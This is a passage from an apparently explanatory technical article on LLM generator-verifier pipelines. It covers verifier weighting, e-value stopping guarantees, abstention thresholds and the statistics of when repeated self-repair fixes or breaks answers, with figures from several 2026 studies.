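The plain average hardly improved on taking the first answer, so most of Weaver's gain came from choosing and weighting the verifiers well. A small set of labels was not enough to learn the weights directly, since accuracy fell by about 20% on average when the researchers trained on 1% of the labels instead of all of them. They also trained a small 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept more than 98% of the accuracy and cut the compute needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

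Weaver's estimates assume that verifiers err independently of one another, given whether the answer is correct. If two verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than chance, and the method can overestimate their accuracy and give both more weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra verifier helped less than the one before, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

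Weaver also always picks an answer, even when all 100 are wrong. A pipeline could instead accept an answer only when its estimated probability of being correct reaches a set minimum. Shared errors would make that estimate too high, so the developer would first need to check it against labelled answers.

### An error limit when the generator adapts

These calculations assume fixed error rates, but a verifier's errors can increase as the generator adapts to it. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) provides a guarantee that limits the expected share of wrong proposals among those the pipeline accepts, however the generator adapts during a run.

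The method needs a log of past runs in which an expensive but trusted check has labelled every proposal as correct or wrong. For each new proposal, it takes the verifier's latest scores and estimates how much more typical they are of correct proposals than of wrong ones. It then compares this number, the proposal's evidence score, with those of wrong proposals from the same round of the past runs:

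e-value = (N + 1) × new evidence score ÷ (new evidence score + sum of the logged ones)

N is the number of logged wrong proposals. Suppose N is 99, their evidence scores sum to 50, and the new proposal scores 25. The new proposal's e-value is (99 + 1) × 25 ÷ (50 + 25), or about 33.3.

If the new proposal is wrong, it is one more wrong proposal from that round. Treating each of the 100 proposals as the new one in turn would give e-values that average exactly 1. A wrong proposal therefore has at most a one-in-50 chance of reaching an e-value of 50. The comparison also accounts for the generator's adaptation, because if wrong proposals tend to get high verifier scores by round 20, the logged ones from that round do too, and a high score counts for less.

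The pipeline then divides its error budget between the rounds. To accept a single proposal, it requires:

e-value ≥ 1 ÷ (error level × share of the budget for that round)

With an error level of 10% and five equal rounds, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50. The proposal with an e-value of 33.3 is below it, so the search continues. A wrong proposal has at most a 2% chance of reaching 50 in each round, so at most 10% over all five. The threshold falls when several proposals do well. For two proposals it is 25, so if a later proposal also reaches 25, the pipeline accepts both that one and the one at 33.3.

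With N logged runs, an e-value cannot exceed N + 1, so it may be unable to reach the high thresholds that long searches require. In a simulation with 50 equal rounds, the threshold for one proposal at the 10% level would be 500, but the 100 logged runs could give an e-value of at most 101. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to work out how far they can lower the thresholds while keeping the guarantee. The simulated verifier became more misleading as each run went on, but with the lowered thresholds the measured error was 8.2%, below the 10% target.

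The 10% guarantee covers all runs, and a run that returns nothing counts as having no errors. Suppose the pipeline stops at its first acceptance and only 20% of runs return anything. Then 10% of all runs could return a wrong answer without breaking the guarantee, and half of the answers users receive would be wrong. A developer who wants to promise a certain precision also has to measure how often the pipeline returns an answer.

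Hegazy and colleagues also tried the method on protein design, where two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, had to build a protein structure around a fixed functional part. In each of 30 rounds, a low-compute verifier scored eight designs by predicting amino acid sequences for them and folding those sequences with a fast model. Four of the eight designs continued from the previous winner, so the generator was adapting to the verifier. The trusted check was AlphaFold 3, a slower and more capable structure predictor.

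Each generator had 300 labelled runs. The researchers held out one run at a time, computed e-values from 199 of the others and used the remaining 100 to adjust the thresholds. They tested error levels from 5% to 20% and stopped after one, five or ten accepted designs. The measured error rose with the permitted level but changed little with the number of accepted designs required to stop. Raising either setting returned more designs. A design counted as correct if AlphaFold 3's predictions met fixed criteria, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory.

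The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the logged ones. A new generator, a changed verifier prompt or harder questions could break it, and the developer would then need to label new runs. Labeling by hand is a lot of work, since 300 runs of 30 rounds contain 9,000 proposals. The method is best suited to pipelines that run the same kind of search many times and have an automatic check that is too resource-intensive to use on every proposal.

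### When no answer qualifies

A strict rule sometimes rejects every candidate answer. In that case, Aksu's version abstains after a fixed number of rejections, and the method of Hegazy and colleagues returns an empty set. Returning the best rejected answer instead would undo the protection the checks provide.

If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, returning answers is better than abstaining only when precision is above c ÷ (c + 1). When c is 19, this threshold is 95%, which the blind-spot example just reaches with five passes if the verifier never rejects a correct answer. When c is 49, the threshold is 98%, which the example can't reach with any number of passes. The pipeline would then need a different verifier or have to send every case to a person.

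Competitions usually don't penalize wrong answers, so the Nemotron system always submitted something. In 2026 it earned full marks on four of the six problems. On the other two, no proof was approved unanimously before the deadline, so the system submitted its highest-ranked proofs, which earned one point each. The verifier had scored those two proofs slightly too high. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot shared with other models, because a separate panel of models also overrated them. The unanimity rule still separated the complete proofs from the incomplete ones, though six problems are too few to estimate an error rate.

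The five-pass rule did much worse on the 30 olympiad problems that Luong and colleagues used. The pipeline failed to produce a complete proof for at least 23 of them, but it abstained on only two.

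## When to stop repairing an answer

In one test by Wu and colleagues, the generator, a small model, correctly worked out that 150 minutes, billed every ten minutes, cost $75. The verifier accepted this answer in only four of eight judgments, so the pipeline asked for a repair. The researchers had deliberately altered the generator's copy of the question to say "every 17 minutes". The generator changed its answer to $40, which was wrong, but the verifier, which still had the original question, accepted it six times out of eight, and the loop ended.

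A repair rewrites the existing answer instead of starting over, so each round can fix a wrong answer or break a correct one. Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how likely each outcome is and how likely the current answer is to be correct.

### The point where repair stops helping

Wu and colleagues describe the loop with four numbers:

- the verifier's false acceptance rate
- the verifier's false rejection rate
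- the repair probability, a, which is the chance that a revision makes a wrong answer correct
- the damage probability, d, which is the chance that a revision makes a correct answer wrong

If the current answer has a probability b of being correct, one more revision changes that probability by:

gain = (1 − b) × a − b × d

The gain is positive only when b is below a ÷ (a + d). If a is 0.4 and d is 0.1, the boundary is 0.8, so an answer with a 60% chance of being correct is worth revising, but one with a 90% chance is not. A developer can also require a minimum gain to justify another round. Requiring at least five percentage points lowers the boundary to 0.7.

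The boundary is also the accuracy that the pipeline approaches if it keeps revising every answer. With the same a and d, accuracy starting at 60% rises to 70%, 75% and 77.5%, while accuracy starting at 90% falls to 85% and 82.5%, so both approach 80%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this pattern earlier for models that revise without a verifier, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. To do better than 80%, the pipeline has to leave answers that are probably correct unchanged.

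The more accurate the generator, therefore, the smaller the share of its correct answers that revision can break without lowering accuracy. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the share of wrong answers fixed (a) has to be more than 3 times the share of correct answers broken (d) when 75% of answers are correct, and more than 19 times when 95% are. In Zhang's results on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its correct ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of answers are correct to begin with. The model already had 89% correct, so revising all its answers lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

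The same formula applies to fresh attempts. If the generator is right 60% of the time on every question, a fresh attempt has an a of 0.6 and a d of 0.4, so its boundary is 0.6. If a repair has an a of 0.4 and a d of 0.1, a fresh attempt is better when b is below 0.4, and the repair is better when b is between 0.4 and 0.8. In practice, a wrong first answer suggests a hard question, so the fresh attempt would probably succeed less than 60% of the time.

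### Turning votes into a decision

The pipeline can't observe b, so it must estimate b from the verifier's votes. Suppose 60% of the generator's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. The odds that an answer is correct start at 1.5 to 1. Each acceptance multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. The table applies this to eight votes, with a boundary of 80%.

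| Acceptances (of 8) | Chance the answer is correct | Chance after one repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 43% | Repair |
| 4 | 34% | 57% | Repair |
| 5 | 83% | 81% | Stop |
| 6 | 98% | 89% | Stop |

One vote moves the estimate from 34% to 83% because the formula treats the eight votes as independent. Repeated verdicts from one model tend to share mistakes, so real votes should move the estimate less.

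After a repair, the estimate for the new answer starts at 57%, and the verifier votes again. Five acceptances would then bring it to about 81%, just enough to stop.

The decision to stop repairing an answer is separate from the decision to accept it. If repair mostly does damage, the boundary might be 30%, and the rule would stop at an answer with a 35% chance of being correct because another round would probably make it worse. VRR-Stop, the rule that Wu and colleagues built from this model, returns that answer. It doesn't limit the share of wrong answers among those it returns, unlike Hegazy and colleagues' method for adaptive generators. A pipeline that has to avoid wrong answers should therefore apply a separate acceptance threshold after the repairs end and abstain if the answer falls short.

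### How the stopping rules compare

To use VRR-Stop, a developer has to estimate all four numbers. Wu and colleagues estimated the verifier's error rates without labels by finding two groups of answers with different acceptance rates in the repeated votes. They estimated a and d from up to 300 labelled pairs of answers from before and after a repair.

The main tests used grade-school maths and small models that checked their own work. In the favourable setting, the generator saw the correct question. In the stress settings, the copy it saw during repair had a changed number or condition. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct after at most five rounds.

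| Rule | Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | Qwen2.5-3B, stress | Llama-3-8B, stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 74.0% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Always repair five times | 87.5% | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| Stop when at least 5 of 8 votes accept | – | 69.0% | – |
| Stop when at least 7 of 8 votes accept | – | 56.2% | – |
| Keep the answer with the most votes | – | 69.6% | 34.3% |
| VRR-Stop | 84.5% | 72.2% | 22.3% |
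| Keep the current best unless a rival gets 5 more votes | 81.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |

Repairing for a fixed number of rounds gave both the best and the worst results. In the favourable setting, a first repair fixed 42% of wrong answers and broke 2% of correct ones, so it was worth revising any answer with less than a 95% chance of being correct, which was nearly all of them. In the Qwen stress setting, a repair fixed 32% and broke 79%, which lowered that boundary to 29%. A single forced round there cut accuracy from 70.0% to 24.6%.

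VRR-Stop used 0.72 rounds on average in that setting and beat five forced rounds by 60.6 points. But its gain over not repairing at all, which is the comparison that matters, was only 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 4.8. The same rule scored 69.4% with the true values of the four numbers, so the errors in the estimates happened to help, which a developer shouldn't count on.

The majority rule did almost as well as not repairing, but the stricter threshold did much worse. Stricter acceptance usually keeps out more wrong answers, but here a rejected answer is sent to be rewritten. The Qwen verifier rejected correct answers in about 18% of votes. If votes were independent, a rule that needs seven acceptances would send about 43% of correct answers for repair, and most of those would come back wrong. A high threshold is safe only when d is low or when the pipeline keeps the old answer.

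### When the votes carry no information

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B as the verifier, which accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones (J = 0.03). Because these rates were so close, VRR-Stop could not use the votes to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Its estimate of the false rejection rate got worse with more data, falling from 27% with 120 answers to 7.7% with 300, while the true rate was 60.9%.

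Take a correct answer that gets three acceptances out of eight, which is typical for this verifier. With the true error rates, those votes are worth almost nothing, and the estimate stays near the starting 80%. With a false rejection rate of 7.7%, five rejections look like overwhelming evidence of a mistake, and the estimate falls to about 0.2%. The boundary was 5%, so the rule ordered a repair, and repairs broke 94% of correct answers. (Wu and colleagues write that the error inflates the estimated probability. Their own formula gives the opposite, which also fits the excessive repairs.)

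Their fallback, VRR-Guard, needs none of these estimates. It keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes, so an answer with four or more acceptances can never be replaced. With Llama, this recovered 79.3%, within a point of never repairing. Keeping whichever answer had the most votes scored 45 points lower, because the highest count is mostly luck when the verifier is uninformative, and each of the five damaged revisions was another chance for a bad answer to get it.

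The fallback gives up some of the gain when repair works, as it did in the favourable setting. It also generates every revision before discarding most of them, so if a developer already knows that repair is harmful, skipping it uses less compute. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five by replaying the same seven settings on which they report results, so a new pipeline may need a different margin. Even so, it is sound to treat a revision as a proposal and keep a saved version to return to. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) recommends similar checkpoints for code repair.

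How well VRR-Stop works depends on both J and the expected gain or loss from another round. In simulations, the rule chose the wrong action 18.3% of the time when J was at most 0.15 and the expected gain or loss was at most ten points, compared with 1.4% when J was above 0.4 or the gain or loss was above 30 points. On a tool-use task with a J of 0.07, the rule did about as well as it would have with the true numbers, but three points worse than never repairing. A sensible first step is to measure J on a few hundred labelled answers. If it is close to zero, the pipeline shouldn't base repairs on those votes.

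### Rates that change from round to round

The formula assumes that a and d stay constant, but the easiest errors get fixed first. In the favourable setting, the repair probability fell from about 42% in the first round to 3% in the fifth. With constant rates, accuracy would have reached about 94% after five rounds, but it reached 87.5%. In the Qwen stress setting, accuracy would have levelled off near 29% with constant rates, but it fell to 11.6%.

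Wu and colleagues also built a case where the rates change suddenly. They cut off the first drafts at 256 tokens, and two rounds of repair raised accuracy from 45% to 87%. From the third round on, they altered the generator's copy of the question, and by the sixth round accuracy had fallen to 12%. VRR-Stop finished at 69% because it used rates from the first round, which could not account for the later change.

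The early rise in that experiment came from finishing truncated answers rather than finding mistakes. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports the same effect in a much larger model, Hy3. A second pass raised its accuracy on 200 grade-school maths questions by eight points, but changed no answers on the 72% of questions where both answers were readable. If a developer counts finished answers as repairs, *a* will look too high. A longer output limit would fix the truncation without a loop.

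Studies of newer models also find that most of the benefit comes early. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.5 on code, and the first two of five passes resolved most of the problems that repair could fix. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to ten attempts, and 53% of the total gain came at the first attempt. When the model saw only the latest critique, in about 38% of the cases that never recovered it wrote the same wrong program all ten times. That share rose to about 49% when the prompt included the full history.

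That study also found that a failed program was 36 times more likely to pass after repair if another first attempt at the same task had passed. So if every first attempt fails, further repair is probably a poor use of the budget.

Where a developer has no measurements, a cap of about two rounds is a reasonable default. The loop should also stop if a revision matches any earlier version, because a model can cycle between versions, and a check against only the last version would never end such a run. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026), models repeatedly looked for bugs without running tests or seeing earlier versions. Many runs settled into cycles in which the model added and removed the same changes, and some cycles alternated between a correct program and a wrong one.

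### How much damage ordinary repair does

Wu and colleagues measured damage probabilities of 62% to 94% in six of their eight settings. Four of those six used altered questions, and all the models were small and from older families. These figures show what the rule does in bad conditions, but they are weak evidence of how often a normal repair breaks a correct answer.

Wang-Lin and colleagues used 800 unaltered C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Starting from correct programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a working program in 29% of rounds when it made small patches and in 17% when it rewrote the whole file. With small patches, it fixed a broken program in only 6% of rounds. At those rates, small patches break more programs than they fix once more than about 17% of the programs are correct, so almost nothing would be worth patching without tests. Whole-file rewriting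 did better on programs that started out wrong, fixing 10% and breaking 7% per round.

Some evidence suggests that larger models do less damage when they reconsider their answers. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how models respond when a user doubts their answer. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters abandoned correct answers at 3.9 times the rate at which it fixed wrong ones. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 0.7. At these rates, the smaller model should reconsider an answer only if its chance of being correct is below 20%, and the larger model only if that chance is below 59%.

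The results from Stav and colleagues allow the same calculation for more capable models. They report changes as a share of all answers, and dividing by the number of answers that were correct or wrong at first gives d and a:

| Model and task | Correct at first | Correct answers broken (d) | Wrong answers fixed (a) | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 76% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
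| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning, open answers | 81% | 0.5% | 9% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 84% | 3.5% | 25% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35% | 38% | 20% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34% | 27% | 16% | 37% |

How often a model turns a correct answer into a wrong one when revising seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the model. Haiku broke none of its correct answers on puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, but 38% of them on multiple-choice reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model when it came out, still broke more than a quarter of its correct answers on very hard questions. When a model can't tell whether its answer is right, asking it to revise is not much better than asking it to guess again.

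Other recent results point the same way, though most are small. In *AhaPro* (2026), Qwen 3.8 Max fixed 23 of 101 wrong first answers to Chinese picture puzzles and made 6 of 101 correct ones wrong, which puts the boundary at about 79%. The model made these changes within a single piece of reasoning, not in a repair loop. On a small set of astronomical images in *AstroAlertBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fixed some answers on a second pass and made no correct ones wrong.

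Liu and Meng derived the same boundary independently in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, but their results are less encouraging. They tested seven models on maths and commonsense questions. Repeated revision raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Only models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones avoided a loss.

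A stronger model may fix a smaller share of its errors, because the ones that remain are harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. After three rounds, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors and DeepSeek only 20%. When a model starts with high accuracy and fixes few of its errors, repair can break more answers than it fixes, even if it rarely breaks a correct one. Stronger models probably break fewer correct answers, but they don't necessarily gain more from a repair loop.

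### Reducing the damage

The damage probability depends on the whole repair step, including the prompt and what the generator can see. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. Llama broke 28 when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when the prompt also contained material from another model. Swapping the models' roles had an even larger effect. On the same 500 arithmetic problems, giving Llama a solution written by Mistral lowered Llama's accuracy from 84% to 67%, and giving Mistral one written by Llama raised Mistral's accuracy from 35% to 85%. A developer who changes the prompt or either model has to measure a and d again.

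A model can introduce far fewer errors when it revises an answer with better information. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested models that correct speech transcripts. When a model revised its own transcripts from the text alone, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the error-free ones, depending on the dataset. With the original audio, it did so in only 1% to 3%. The model also fixed slightly fewer errors with the audio, because it made fewer changes overall.

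The wording of the revision prompt also affects whether repair helps. Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything, which cut the share of correct answers it broke from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Zhang compared five revision prompts on 11 models and found that stronger encouragement to switch answers broke more answers than it fixed. A system can also repair several independent answers and take a vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) notes that a harmful change to one answer then rarely affects the result.

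A pipeline can also decide whether to revise an answer before generating the revision. Zhang trained a small classifier to do this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and revising only the selected answers produced none of that gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, but they show why a developer should compare any stopping rule with never revising and always revising.

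These comparisons need a record of each answer before and after revision, because total accuracy doesn't show the two rates separately. Reitich illustrates this with the GPT-4 result from Huang and colleagues, where one round of self-correction reduced the number of correct answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. The model could have broken 8 answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9 that were wrong. Repair would gain nothing in the first case, but in the second, a verifier that protected the correct answers from revision would bring accuracy to 100%.
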